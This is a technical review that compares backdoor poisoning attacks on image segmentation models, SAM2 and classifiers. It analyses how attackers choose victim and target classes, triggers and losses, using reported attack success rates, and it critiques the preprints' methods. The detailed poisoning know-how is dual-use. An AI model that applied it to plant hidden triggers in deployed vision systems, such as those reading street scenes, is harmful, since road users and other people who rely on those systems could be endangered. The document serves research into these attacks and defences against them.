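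There are signs that the BadSeg rerun used a different line. Zhang and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between original and triggered images, which falls as the alteration grows. For pixel values from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. If the trigger changes a share f of the pixels, the MSE is largest when all of them go from pure white to pure black, which gives 255² × f. The PSNR therefore can't be lower than −10 log₁₀ f. The reported value for the black line is 10.74, so f must be at least 0.084.

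The original 8-pixel line, placed along the top edge, would cover 8.4 per cent of an image only if the image were no more than 95 pixels high. In an image 256 pixels high, which is small for a street scene, the line couldn't lower the PSNR below 15. Unless Zhang and colleagues computed the PSNR in an unusual way, their line was much thicker than the original.

A thicker line should be easier to learn, which makes the low score even more surprising. Cropping may explain it. Training programs often cut random pieces out of large images, and a piece from the lower part of a street scene would contain the altered labels without the line at the top. The network would then be less likely to learn to connect the two. Neither preprint discusses the discrepancy, and without the code for both reruns this explanation is a guess. The 18 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the original attack fails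 on driving scenes, and much of BadSeg's large improvement over it may come from how the baseline was set up.

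## Which class the victim pixels are turned into

An attacker who wants cars to disappear from a street scene must have their pixels labeled as something else, and some labels, such as road, sidewalk or sky, may work better than others. Zhang and colleagues, who developed BadSeg, recommend a target class that the network represents similarly to the victim class, while Abbasi and colleagues, who developed ConSeg, recommend one that usually appears in the same images as the victim. Road meets both criteria as a target for cars, but the evidence for each criterion is weaker than the researchers claim in their preprints.

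### Similar classes

A segmentation network turns each pixel into a list of numbers, its features, before it assigns a class. Zhang and colleagues average the features of all the pixels in a class to get a class centre, then measure the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between centres. Suppose a network had only two features and saw two pixels of each class:

| Class | Features of its pixels | Class centre | Distance from car |
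|---|---|---|---|
| car | (4, 2) and (6, 2) | (5, 2) | 0 |
| road | (1, 6) and (3, 6) | (2, 6) | 5 |
| sky | (10, 10) and (12, 10) | (11, 10) | 10 |

The distance from car to road is √((5 − 2)² + (2 − 6)²) = √25 = 5. An attacker following this rule would turn the cars into road rather than sky. Real networks have hundreds of features, but the calculation is the same.

The BadSeg attacker can't see inside the victim's network, so they compute the distances on a substitute. The choice of substitute seems to matter little. PSPNet and DeepLabV3 share 19 of their 20 closest pairs, and ConvNeXt-T shares 13 with each of them.

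The 19 classes form 171 pairs. On ConvNeXt-T, the closest pair is building and vegetation, at a normalised distance of 0.067, followed by car and road at 0.074. Sidewalk and road rank 17th (0.189), and car and person rank 18th (0.192).

These distances reflect more than visual similarity. A sidewalk looks more like a road than a car does, yet the car is closer to the road by this measure, and no two kinds of vehicle are among the 20 closest pairs. One possible reason is that the network mixes information from the surroundings into each pixel's features, so a car pixel's features include some information about the road beneath it. If so, the distances partly measure which classes occur together, the basis of the other rule.

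### Classes that occur together

Abbasi and colleagues report that pixels of a victim class are easier to relabel when the target class usually occurs alongside it. Their reasoning starts from how segmentation networks use context. DeepLabV3, for example, applies 3 × 3 filters at several spacings. A filter's nine sample points span a patch three pixels wide at a spacing of one, and seven pixels wide at a spacing of three. The network combines the results to take in each pixel's surroundings, so a label that clashes with those surroundings is harder to learn.

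ConSeg is an attempt to reduce the conflict by imitating the target's usual company. After giving the victim region the target label, the attacker changes a few random pixels inside it to classes that often share a picture with the target. Here a person (4) becomes road (2), with sidewalk (1) and car (3) as the companions:

```
correct       simple          ConSeg
labels        relabelling     labels
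2 4 4 2       2 2 2 2         2 2 1 2
2 4 4 2       2 2 2 2         2 2 2 2
2 4 4 2       2 2 2 2         2 3 2 2
```

The main experiments changed four pixels for each of five companion classes, or 20 of the 65,536 pixels in an image. The trigger was an ordinary object, such as a motorcycle, cut out of another picture in the dataset and pasted in with its correct label.

It isn't obvious why the scattered labels should help. Labels are not part of the network's input, so they add no context to the image. They only change the outputs the network is trained to produce. If a person covers 1,000 pixels, and 20 of them in unpredictable places have other labels while the rest are labelled road, the standard training loss pushes the network towards a probability of 98 per cent for road. That should make the network slightly less confident, but Abbasi and colleagues say that it becomes more confident.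 Their formal objective also describes changing the labels around the victim, but their algorithm changes labels inside it.

### What ConSeg gained

Abbasi and colleagues compared ConSeg with the 2021 attack by Li and colleagues, which relabels the victim and does nothing else. They state an average gain of 15.55 per cent in attack success rate (ASR). The 18 comparisons in their own results table give a somewhat smaller average of 14.3 percentage points, from 83.5 to 97.8 per cent. Averaging the table by network shows where the gain was largest:

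| Network | Simple relabelling | ConSeg | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | 86.6% | 98.0% | 11.4 |
| PSPNet | 86.8% | 98.8% | 12.0 |
| CFNet | 77.0% | 96.6% | 19.6 |

CFNet is designed to exploit classes that occur together. Labels that break the usual patterns should therefore disrupt it most, and simple relabelling did work worst on it. This is probably the best evidence for the context hypothesis in the preprint, though Abbasi and colleagues don't discuss it.

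The comparison is flawed because the two attacks also used different triggers. In the illustrated example, the simple attack's trigger is a building and ConSeg's is a pasted motorcycle. Most street scenes already contain buildings, which makes a building a poor trigger, so some of the gain may come from ConSeg's better trigger. In a separate test that varied only the scattered labels, adding them raised the ASR on every network, so they also seem to help.

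The main experiments don't test whether companion classes make better targets. Abbasi and colleagues turned riders into road, people into sidewalk and, in a set of everyday photographs, people into cats. None of these victims is among the five most common companions that the preprint lists for its target, yet ConSeg averaged about 98 per cent on all three datasets. The further pairs they tried each scored above 96 per cent. The scattered labels may make up for a badly chosen target, or the choice may never have mattered much. Running the simple attack with companion and non-companion targets on one dataset would help to settle this, but the preprint's tables don't include that comparison.

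The tests of individual settings are also hard to interpret. On DeepLabV3+ with Cityscapes, the ASR was about the same with one, two or three companion classes. The preprint reports that it rose by 5.13 per cent with a fourth and "further" by 8.75 per cent with a fifth, but does not make clear whether these are percentage points or whether the second figure includes the first. If the five-class run is the one in the main results, which scored 94.5 per cent, the runs with one to three classes must have scored between about 81 and 87 per cent. Simple relabelling reached 89.5 per cent on the same network and dataset, so it may have worked better than using one to three companion classes.

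Each extra class also added four altered pixels, and the ASR rose when Abbasi and colleagues altered more pixels per class. The gain could therefore come from the number of altered labels rather than the choice of classes. To separate these two explanations, they would have to scatter the same number of labels from classes that rarely appear with the target.

Other changes had little effect. Replacing the motorcycle with six different ones, three of them from another dataset, gave ASRs of 94.1 to 94.5 per cent, and moving it onto other surfaces gave 89 to 96 per cent. The network may have learned to recognise motorcycles in general, or it may label riders as road even when there is no trigger, which the mean accuracy could hide. The preprint doesn't report how many rider pixels become road without the trigger.

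### Random labels elsewhere in the image

The long-range version of the Influencer attack changes far more labels than ConSeg, and it changes them outside the victim region. Lan and colleagues relabelled 50,000 pixels in each poisoned image, 9.5 per cent of a Cityscapes picture at the size they used. They tried four kinds of replacement label:

| Replacement label | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
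| No label | ASR fell |
| One fixed class | ASR fell |
| Any class in the dataset | ASR rose once the changes reached 30,000 pixels, but segmentation accuracy suffered |
| Any class present in the same image | ASR rose most consistently |

Noisy labels alone are therefore not enough. In Lan and colleagues' explanation of the successful version, the network has to use information from the rest of the image to predict which wrong labels are likely at a given pixel, and this makes it more likely to pick up a distant trigger. Blank labels and a single fixed class don't require it to use that information.

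Labels from the whole dataset shouldn't encourage it much either, but many of them will match a class in the picture by chance. About 63 per cent would match in an image containing 12 of the 19 classes.

Relabelling more pixels raised the attack success rate only up to a point. On Cityscapes the rate levelled off at 50,000 pixels, and on Pascal VOC it fell beyond that number. Above 75,000 pixels, accuracy on clean images also fell.

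This relabelling greatly improved the attack that turns cars into road. Cars and roads already appear together in almost every street scene, so the gain can't come from resolving a conflict between the two classes. Context seems to matter here because it carries the trigger's influence across the image, whether or not the victim and target classes usually appear together.

### Testing the similarity rule

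The BadSeg preprint contains a more direct test of similarity. Zhang and colleagues kept the car as the victim on ConvNeXt-T and tried every background class as the target:

| Target for car pixels | ASR | Rank among the 20 closest pairs |
|---|---|---|
| road | 94.28% | 2 |
| vegetation | 94.27% | not listed |
| building | 92.88% | 20 |
| sidewalk | 92.80% | 8 |
| traffic sign | 92.75% | not listed |
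| sky | 92.50% | not listed |
| traffic light | 92.46% | not listed |
| pole | 91.87% | 5 |
| terrain | 91.54% | not listed |
| fence | 90.83% | not listed |
| wall | 90.58% | not listed |

Zhang and colleagues point out that road, the closest target, has the highest ASR. But vegetation is only 0.01 points behind, and the pair of car and vegetation is not among the 20 closest on any of the three networks. Pole, the second-closest target, ranks eighth out of eleven by ASR. The average ASR is 93.0 per cent for the four listed targets and 92.1 per cent for the other seven.

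A difference that small may be noise. The eleven scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Lan and colleagues kept the target the same and repeated individual tests three times with the trigger near a car, and they still found standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 points. Their network and dataset were different, so this is only a rough guide. Turning cars into other objects made little difference either, with ASRs from 91.6 per cent for riders to 93.5 per cent for people.

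The rule might still hold when poisoned images are scarce. Zhang and colleagues argue that distant pairs need more poisoning, but these tests appear to have used a rate of 20 per cent, at which every target may already be close to its maximum. Repeating the tests at 1 or 2 per cent would test their claim better.

In Lan and colleagues' tests, attacks didn't work better when the victim and target classes were similar. Turning sky into road worked slightly better than turning cars into road, although the BadSeg preprint uses road and sky as its example of distant classes. Turning buses into trucks, which look much alike, worked less well than either. The context hypothesis fits these results better, since most street scenes contain both sky and road. Lan and colleagues attribute the high score for turning buildings into sky to the two always being next to each other. But the pairs also differ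 in victim class, which can matter far more than the target class.

### Rare victims

Zhang and colleagues also kept road as the target and varied the victim:

| Victim turned into road | ASR |
|---|---|
| car | 94.3% |
| bicycle | 79.7% |
| bus | 78.5% |
| person | 75.0% |
| truck | 72.6% |
| rider | 40.5% |
| motorcycle | 40.5% |
| train | 1.4% |

They plot these scores against distance and conclude that the attack works better on victims that are more similar to road. But they also suggest that the attack fails on trains because trains are rare. If so, rarity could also explain the low scores for riders and motorcycles, and similarity may matter less than the plot suggests. The preprint doesn't report how often each class occurs.

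Attacks involving trains fail only when trains are the victim class. Turning cars into trains had an ASR of 92.8 per cent. An attacker can relabel any number of car pixels as "train", so a rare target class needn't be a problem. A rare victim class is a problem because the attacker needs real images of it. BDD100K has 7,000 training images in the split that Abbasi and colleagues used, so poisoning 20 per cent of them would take 1,400 images containing trains. There may not be that many, and the BadSeg preprint doesn't give the number that Zhang and colleagues found.

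Rarity can also distort the distances themselves. A class centre based on few examples is imprecise, and the error tends to push it away from the other centres. If d is the true distance from a common class, s² the total variance of the features between objects of the rare class, and n the number of those objects, then

expected squared distance = d² + s²/n.

If d were 5 and s² were 110 (invented values), the typical measured distance would be 5.01 with 1,000 objects and √(25 + 11) = 6 with ten, so the rare class would look 20 per cent further away than it is. Six of the eight object classes (truck, bus, train, rider, motorcycle and bicycle) appear in none of the three lists of closest pairs. Some might appear there if the dataset had more examples of them.

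One ConSeg result also suggests that the number of examples matters. Turning only riders into road scored 94.5 per cent, but when Abbasi and colleagues also attacked cars and people, the score for riders rose to 99.3 per cent. Riders were no more similar to road than before, but the network had been trained on more examples of things turning into road when the trigger was present. People may have helped most, though, because they look like riders. Lan and colleagues saw no such benefit. Attacking cars and people together scored 79.2 per cent, between the 82.3 for cars alone and the 74.8 for people alone.

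To separate rarity from similarity, researchers could make cars as rare as trains. They would keep labels on only a few cars, matching the trains in number, size and spread across images. They would mark all other car pixels as unlabelled so that training ignores them, and leave the rest of each image unchanged. They would then poison car images to turn cars into road, using the same number of images as they could poison for trains. They would measure the distances between classes on a clean network trained with all the cars, so that rarity doesn't distort them.

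If the ASR fell from 94 per cent to almost nothing, rarity would be enough to explain the result for trains. If it stayed high, something else about trains would have to be the cause, such as how little they resemble road. Repeating the test with a dissimilar target, such as wall, would show whether similarity matters more when examples are scarce. Each run should also include the clean network's accuracy on the victim class, since a network that can't recognise trains has little chance of learning to relabel them.

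## Empty masks and forced shapes in promptable models

With SAM2, the attacker chooses a mask instead of a target class. In the BadVSFM experiments, an empty mask scored more than twice as high as a circle in the centre of the frame. In the BadSeg experiments, there was almost no difference between erasing a mask and changing its shape. The two preprints come from different groups, which also disagree about whether an attacker can backdoor SAM2 just by poisoning its training data.

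### Why ordinary poisoning failed

Before they designed BadVSFM, Zhang and colleagues tried four existing attacks on SAM2. They poisoned 5 per cent of the training data and used an empty mask as the target. The triggers were a solid patch in the corner of the frame (BadNet), a faint random texture (Blended), a slight warp of the whole frame (WaNet), and a change to the frame's broad patterns of light and colour (FIBA). On the LVOS videos, all four attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of zero with every type of prompt. On DAVIS, their ASR was zero with box and mask prompts and at most 4.0 per cent with point prompts.

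The prompt is probably a large part of the reason. An image classifier receives only the image, so nothing else in the input contradicts the trigger. SAM2 also receives the user's click, which still lands on the object when the trigger is present. In 95 per cent of the training data, the correct response to a click is to segment whatever is under it, so a model that does this regardless of the patch will be right on almost all of that data.

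Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in the image encoder, the part of SAM2 that turns a frame into numerical features. Each training example produces a gradient, which shows how to change the network's weights to reduce the error on that example. They compared the gradients a and b from a clean frame and a triggered frame using the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|).

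The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. With ordinary poisoning, the mean and median were between 0.262 and 0.285, and 4.8 per cent of pairs had a negative cosine. With BadVSFM, the mean and median were both −0.214, and 95.2 per cent of pairs had a negative cosine.

A cosine of 0.27 means that the best small step for the clean frame also reduces the error on the triggered frame, by 27 per cent as much as the best step for the triggered frame would. At −0.214, the same step increases the triggered frame's error. The researchers conclude that ordinary training fits both kinds of frame in much the same way, so the encoder never learns separate features for the trigger. Their attention maps, which show the parts of a frame that most influence the encoder, support this. After ordinary poisoning, the maps for clean and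 triggered frames were almost identical. After BadVSFM, the maps for triggered frames had a bright spot exactly where the patch was.

These measurements show that the two methods produce different encoders, but they don't establish why ordinary poisoning failed. When researchers train one network for several tasks, they usually treat opposed gradients as an obstacle, because progress on one task undoes progress on another, so opposed gradients alone shouldn't make a backdoor easier to learn. BadVSFM gives the encoder different goals for clean and triggered frames, and the negative cosine may simply result from that. The preprint also doesn't specify which loss produced the gradients or when in training the researchers measured them.

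### The two stages of BadVSFM

BadVSFM trains the encoder and then the mask decoder. Both stages use a reference model, a copy of SAM2 trained only on clean data.

In stage 1, the attacker picks a target image t and trains the encoder to give every triggered frame the same features as t. Clean frames should keep the features that the reference model gives them. If f is the encoder in training and f′ is the reference encoder, the loss is

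L₁ = λ₁ × (average of |f(x) − f′(t)|² over triggered frames) + (average of |f(x) − f′(x)|² over clean frames).

Suppose the features were only two numbers, with (2, 1) for a clean frame and (5, 5) for the target image. A small patch would barely change the frame's features before training, so the triggered version would start near (2, 1), at a squared distance of about 3² + 4² = 25 from the target. Training reduces that distance while keeping the clean frame's features at (2, 1). If it succeeded completely, every triggered frame would have the features (5, 5), and the decoder could no longer tell a triggered street from a triggered beach.

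Stage 2 keeps the encoder fixed and trains the decoder to output the attacker's mask for triggered frames, whether the prompt is a point, a box or a mask. Two standard losses, binary cross-entropy and Dice, measure how far the output is from that mask. A third term penalises any difference between the decoder's output on clean frames and the reference decoder's output.

The preprint's formulas average over triggered and clean frames separately, and with λ₁ at its usual value of 1, the two averages count equally. When 5 per cent of the frames carry the trigger, each triggered frame therefore has 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the influence of a clean one, whereas in ordinary poisoning every frame normally counts the same. The preprint doesn't discuss this extra weight, but some of BadVSFM's advantage could come from it if the code follows the formulas.

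Giving triggered frames extra weight isn't enough when only the decoder is trained. Stage 2 without stage 1 uses the same weighting and scored just 3.9 per cent with point prompts. But the preprint has no test of ordinary training of the whole model with that extra weight. Zhang and colleagues varied the weights λ₁ and λ₂ from 0.5 to 2 and found little change, but a triggered frame still counts between 9.5 and 38 times as much as a clean one over that range.

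BadVSFM also takes little compute. Training on DAVIS took 167 minutes on a server with eight graphics processors, compared with 98 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Empty mask against circle

The direct comparison of the two targets used the solid patch on DAVIS, with 5 per cent poisoning:

| Target output | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty mask | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
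| Centred circle | 42.0% | 38.0% | 14.7% |

The first row counts frames and the second averages overlap, so the gap between them doesn't directly measure how much more often the empty mask worked.

The circle's score with mask prompts limits how much of the overlap can be accidental. Suppose that the trigger either produces a perfect circle or leaves the object's mask as it was. The accidental overlap between the objects and the circle then can't average more than 14.7 per cent, which is the score with mask prompts. The videos are the same for all three prompts, so this limit should hold roughly for points and boxes too. With points, the trigger must then have produced the circle on at least (0.420 − 0.147)/(1 − 0.147) = 32 per cent of the frames, and at most 42 per cent. With boxes, the range is 27 to 38 per cent. With mask prompts, the range starts at zero, so the circle may never have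 appeared.

The empty mask really is more than twice as reliable under this all-or-nothing assumption. If the model instead draws a slightly misplaced circle on nearly every frame, the two targets could be about equally reliable with point prompts.

Zhang and colleagues tested the empty mask much more widely than the circle. On DAVIS, the choice of trigger made a large difference:

| Trigger, with BadVSFM training | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
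|---|---|---|---|
| Faint texture (Blended) | 95.3% | 94.1% | 66.1% |
| Solid patch (BadNet) | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Warped frame (WaNet) | 85.5% | 87.0% | 43.6% |
| Altered light and colour (FIBA) | 64.9% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

The results on LVOS were all within four points of these. Everyday objects worked as well as the patch. With point prompts, the ASR was between 91 and 94 per cent when the trigger was a generated leaf, traffic cone or baseball.

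### Why mask prompts resist

The preprint attributes the lower scores for boxes and masks to the extra spatial information in those prompts. A box fits closely around the object, and a mask prompt contains the object's exact outline in the first frame. This explanation fits the mask results well, but with the empty target, boxes scored much lower than clicks only for FIBA, the weakest of the four triggers. Boxes scored within about a point of clicks for two other triggers and slightly higher for the warped frame.

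The difference probably arises because SAM2 relies less on the image when the prompt is a mask than when it is a click or box. A click could refer to a shirt, the person wearing it or the whole crowd, and a box doesn't specify the object's outline. The decoder must infer the rest from the encoder's features, which the trigger has replaced. A mask prompt already specifies the object's outline in the first frame. Through SAM2's memory, it can also guide the output later in the video without relying on the replaced features.

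A frame that doesn't count as a success for the attacker may still have a wrong mask. If stage 1 gives all triggered frames similar features, the current frame will closely match the first one in memory, and the decoder might redraw the object where it was at the start of the video, which would be wrong once the object had moved. To check this, the researchers would need to report the overlap with the correct mask on triggered frames.

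The resistance also weakens as the attacker poisons more of the data:

| Poisoning rate | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 91.5% | 89.6% | 47.2% |
| 5% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| 10% | 95.2% | 93.1% | 63.1% |
| 15% | 92.1% | 95.3% | 74.3% |

The BadVSFM attacker has no need to keep the rate low, so the figure of 48 per cent is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. Related models can also be more vulnerable. With the faint texture and mask prompts, the ASR was 88.6 per cent on BioSAM2, a biomedical version of SAM2, compared with 66.1 per cent on SAM2. Prompting a model with careful masks is safer than prompting it with clicks, but users cannot depend on the margin.

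### Why an empty mask may be easier

The best clue comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues left out one of the two stages. The target was the empty mask:

| Training | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 only | 94.4% | 94.5% | 39.5% |
| Stage 2 only | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Both stages | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |

Stage 1 never uses the attacker's mask. It shifts the features of triggered frames and leaves the decoder unchanged, yet the decoder returned an empty mask on 94 per cent of frames with point and box prompts. The researchers conclude that both stages are necessary. That seems right for clean accuracy, which stage 1 alone damaged considerably, but stage 2 did not make the attack any better at producing empty masks with point or box prompts.

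The apparent benefit of the two-stage setup with mask prompts is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues later tested physical changes to the trigger, they measured what seems to be the same setup again and got 91.8, 93.1 and 42.7 per cent. The first two figures are close to the originals, but the third, for mask prompts, is 5.6 points lower. If results with mask prompts vary that much, the gain from 39.5 to 48.3 per cent could be considerably smaller than it looks.

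One explanation is that SAM2 returns an empty mask whenever the features don't match the prompt. A click on features that contain no recognisable object may produce SAM2's normal "no object" output, as if the object had left the frame. The attacker then only has to disrupt the match to force an empty mask, but forcing a circle also requires training the decoder to draw a shape it would never otherwise produce. This is an inference from the stage 1 result, and the preprint doesn't test it.

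Attacks on unmodified SAM models give it some indirect support. According to *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025), early attacks needed to know where the user's prompt would be, so researchers turned to the image encoder. Newer attacks slightly change the picture to move the encoder's features as far as possible from their normal values, whatever the prompt. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) describes DarkSAM, a related attack in which a single perturbation stops SAM from segmenting the objects in many different images. Both papers concern adversarial examples, not backdoors. *Vanish into Thin Air* also warns that methods for SAM don't transfer directly to SAM2, because SAM2 takes video input and has a different architecture.

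Another possible explanation for the empty masks is the target image, which the preprint does not specify. If it was a plain grey rectangle, stage 1 taught the encoder to represent every triggered frame as a grey rectangle, and a sound decoder would correctly find no objects. The 94 per cent figure would then be a consequence of the attacker's choice of image. If the target was an ordinary photograph full of objects, the result would be much stronger evidence that displaced features tend to produce empty masks.

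Repeating stage 1 with several target images would settle this. Repeating the circle attack with a picture of a plain disc in the centre as the target image would also help. If the circle's score rose sharply, its earlier low score would be due more to the choice of target image than to the shape.

The position of the trigger made little difference to how often the attack produced an empty mask, which fits either explanation. Zhang and colleagues placed the trigger in the four corners, the centre and random positions. The ASR stayed between 92.8 and 95.4 per cent with point prompts and between 46.0 and 48.3 per cent with mask prompts. Stage 1 changes the features of the whole frame, so the trigger doesn't need to be near the object.

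Heavy JPEG compression raised the ASR from 91.8 to 98.0 per cent with points and from 42.7 to 76.1 per cent with mask prompts, which is puzzling because compression should, if anything, damage the trigger. Compression may also damage the object, leaving SAM2 even less to match with the prompt. But darkening the frames lowered the ASR with mask prompts to 35.9 per cent, and blurring them lowered it to 38.3, so poor image quality doesn't always help the attacker. The preprint doesn't show how often a clean SAM2 returns an empty mask on the same compressed frames, so some of the rise may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

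### What the Dice loss does with an empty target

The losses in stage 2 might also favour one target over the other. The Dice loss, which is common in segmentation, compares the model's probabilities with the target mask:

Dice loss = 1 − (2 Σ pᵢqᵢ + ε) / (Σ pᵢ + Σ qᵢ + ε).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability that pixel i belongs to the object, qᵢ is 1 if the pixel is in the target mask and 0 otherwise, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an empty target every qᵢ is 0. If S is the sum of all the probabilities, the loss becomes

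1 − ε/(S + ε) = S/(S + ε),

and its slope with respect to S is

ε/(S + ε)².

The preprint doesn't give the value of ε. With ε = 1, the loss behaves like this:

| S | Dice loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.99995 | 0.0000000025 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

If the model confidently marks an object of 20,000 pixels, removing half of them barely changes the Dice loss, so the loss provides almost no training signal at first. It becomes useful only when almost no marked pixels remain. A smaller ε would make the loss drop even more suddenly.

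S also includes low probabilities in the background. A model normally marks a pixel only if its probability is above 0.5, so a probability of 0.01 everywhere on a frame of 854 by 480 pixels would give an empty mask, which is exactly what the attacker wants. But S would be about 4,100, and the Dice loss would still be 0.9998.

Binary cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. For an empty target, it is the average of −log(1 − pᵢ) over all the pixels, so its gradient lowers the probability of each confident pixel however many there are. For a pixel with a probability of 0.99 in the 20,000-pixel object on a frame of that size, with ε = 1, the cross-entropy gradient on the logit is about 100,000 times as large as the Dice gradient. The optimiser in these experiments, AdamW, rescales gradients, so a tiny gradient can still produce normal-sized steps if it is the only one. In stage 2, however, the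 gradient from the loss that protects clean frames can outweigh it.

The circle is a much better target for the Dice loss than the empty mask. If the object has 20,000 pixels and doesn't overlap the circle, which has about 23,450, the slope for a pixel inside the circle is about 2/43,450, or 0.00005. That is about 18,000 times the slope for an empty target. The loss starts to fall as soon as the model fills in any part of the circle. By this reasoning, the circle should be easier to learn than the empty mask, but the scores suggest the opposite.

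Stage 1 may reconcile the two. If the displaced features have already emptied most of the masks, S may be small enough for the Dice loss to remove the last few pixels. If the model still segments the object after stage 1, as it often does with mask prompts, the Dice loss would contribute very little.

This predicts that Dice alone should do worse than cross-entropy alone with mask prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested both, with an empty target:

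| Losses for triggered frames in stage 2 | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Dice | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% |
| Cross-entropy only | 94.0% | 64.2% | 35.4% |
| Dice only | 93.7% | 61.1% | 31.6% |

Dice alone came last with mask prompts, but by only 3.8 points, less than the difference between the two measurements of the full method. With box prompts, Stage 1 alone scored 94.5 per cent. Adding a second stage with either loss on its own undid about a third of the attack, while adding one with both losses undid almost none of it, and the formulas don't explain this difference. The Dice calculation is mathematically correct, but something else in the training clearly matters more.

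### No gap in the BadSeg results

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of BadSeg on SAM2 with three kinds of target. The ASR was 91.3 per cent for distorting the mask, 90.8 per cent for erasing it and 91.7 per cent for adding a mask where there was no object. Erasure came last, though the whole range is less than a point and the preprint gives only single values. The experiment differs from BadVSFM in almost every respect:

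| | BadVSFM | BadSeg on SAM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SAM2 base-plus | sam2-hiera-T, a lightweight version |
| Data | videos of everyday scenes | 2,187 photographs, mostly of chemistry experiments |
| Attack | custom losses in two stages | optimised trigger and altered masks |
| Change of shape | a circle in a fixed place | a change to the mask's shape, position or extent |
| Prompts | point, box and mask | not stated |
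| Poisoning rate | 5% in the main tests | not stated for SAM2 |
| ASR | empty frames, or overlap with the circle | not defined for masks |

The targets alone could explain the lack of a gap. A distorted mask can still follow the object. If the target is the correct mask with a wider border, for example, the prompt helps the model find the object, and only the outline has to change. A circle in a fixed position, however, requires the model to ignore the prompt completely.

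A clean model can also score well against a distorted target. Suppose the object is a rectangle of 200 by 300 pixels, and the target extends it by 20 pixels on every side. The correct mask has 60,000 pixels and the target has 81,600, so a clean model that segments the object perfectly would overlap the target by 74 per cent. If the distortion score is an average overlap, 91 per cent is much weaker evidence that the attack worked than it seems.

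The erasure score depends just as heavily on the definition. If the researchers counted pixels, as in their main experiments, a score of 90.8 per cent could mean that the model removed 90.8 per cent of every object, which would score zero under BadVSFM's stricter rule. It could also mean that the model completely emptied 90.8 per cent of the masks, which would be close to BadVSFM's result with points.

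The definition also matters for the disagreement about ordinary poisoning. BadSeg's attacker optimises the trigger on a substitute model and then alters the training masks, without special losses or a separate stage for the encoder. If this attack achieves an ASR above 90 per cent on SAM2, the architecture can't be as resistant to poisoned data as the BadVSFM baselines suggest.

The metric may not be the only reason for the difference. BadSeg's main experiments on driving scenes appear to use a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, and the SAM2 test may have done the same. Still photographs don't involve SAM2's memory of earlier frames. A model that has to adapt to glassware and liquids may also change more during training than one that learns from everyday videos, which would give it more opportunity to learn the trigger.

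The quickest check would be to run the ordinary solid-patch attack on BadSeg's photographs at several poisoning rates and count the completely empty masks. If the ASR stayed near zero, the BadVSFM explanation would look stronger, and the main risk would come from downloading a model that someone else trained. If the ASR rose towards 90 per cent, people who fine-tune SAM2 on masks collected from the internet would also be exposed, even if they started with Meta's original weights.

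## Target choice in image classifiers and object detectors

Li and colleagues, using a black line as the trigger, found it easier to make a segmentation network relabel the whole image than only the people in it. Attacks on classifiers and object detectors are also harder when the target depends on what is in the picture. These attacks provide less evidence that inventing an object is always easier than hiding one.

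### One label or several

In the usual attack on a classifier, every image with the trigger gets the same label, whatever it shows. This is an all-to-one attack. In an all-to-X attack, one trigger leads to X different labels, and the image's true class determines which one it gets. A common version numbers the K classes from 0 and moves each image to the next class:

G(y) = (y + 1) mod K,

where y is the correct class and G(y) is the target. With ten classes, the trigger turns class 3 into class 4 and class 9 into class 0.

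The network must still recognise an image's true class to output the target label assigned to that class. If it recognises 90 per cent of clean cat images, it will probably give the assigned label to no more than about 90 per cent of triggered cat images.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, measured how the attack success rate (ASR) changed with the number of targets on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With a white square as the trigger and 5 per cent of the images poisoned, the ASR was 97.4 per cent for one target, 89.2 for two and 86.7 for ten, so most of the drop came with the second target. When they poisoned only 0.2 per cent of the images, the ASR fell much more steeply, from 87.8 per cent for one target to 50.7 for five and 43.8 for ten.

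### Distant targets

Earlier all-to-X attacks used the next-class rule or assigned targets at random. Wang and colleagues instead train a substitute model, average its features for each class, and group classes with similar averages, such as cats and dogs. They then give each group a different target, chosen to maximize the total distance between classes and their targets.

The second step has to consider all the groups together. Suppose the summed distances were as follows (the numbers are invented):

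| Group | Distance to truck | Distance to ship |
|---|---|---|
| cat and dog | 18 | 17 |
| deer and horse | 16 | 11 |

If cats and dogs were assigned to truck, their most distant target, the total would be 18 + 11 = 29. Assigning them to ship instead leaves truck for deer and horses and raises the total to 17 + 16 = 33.

The table shows the average gain in ASR over the simpler mappings, in percentage points. CIFAR100 has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

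| Dataset | Fewest targets tested | Half as many targets as classes | As many targets as classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 5.2 (2 targets) | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR100 | 25.8 (10 targets) | 17.5 | 5.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 (20 targets) | 14.0 | 6.4 |

In the last column every class is its own group, so grouping can't help. The gain of about 6 points there must come entirely from the choice of targets. The much larger gains with fewer targets on CIFAR100 and Tiny-ImageNet probably come mostly from the grouping.

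The BadSeg preprint uses the same kind of class averages but recommends the nearest target rather than the most distant. The two recommendations may suit different tasks. An all-to-X network has to keep several groups apart while the trigger is present, and nearby targets could make it confuse the groups. A segmentation attack that only turns cars into road doesn't have this problem. Abbasi and colleagues recommend targets that often appear beside the victim, a criterion that doesn't apply when the whole image gets one label.

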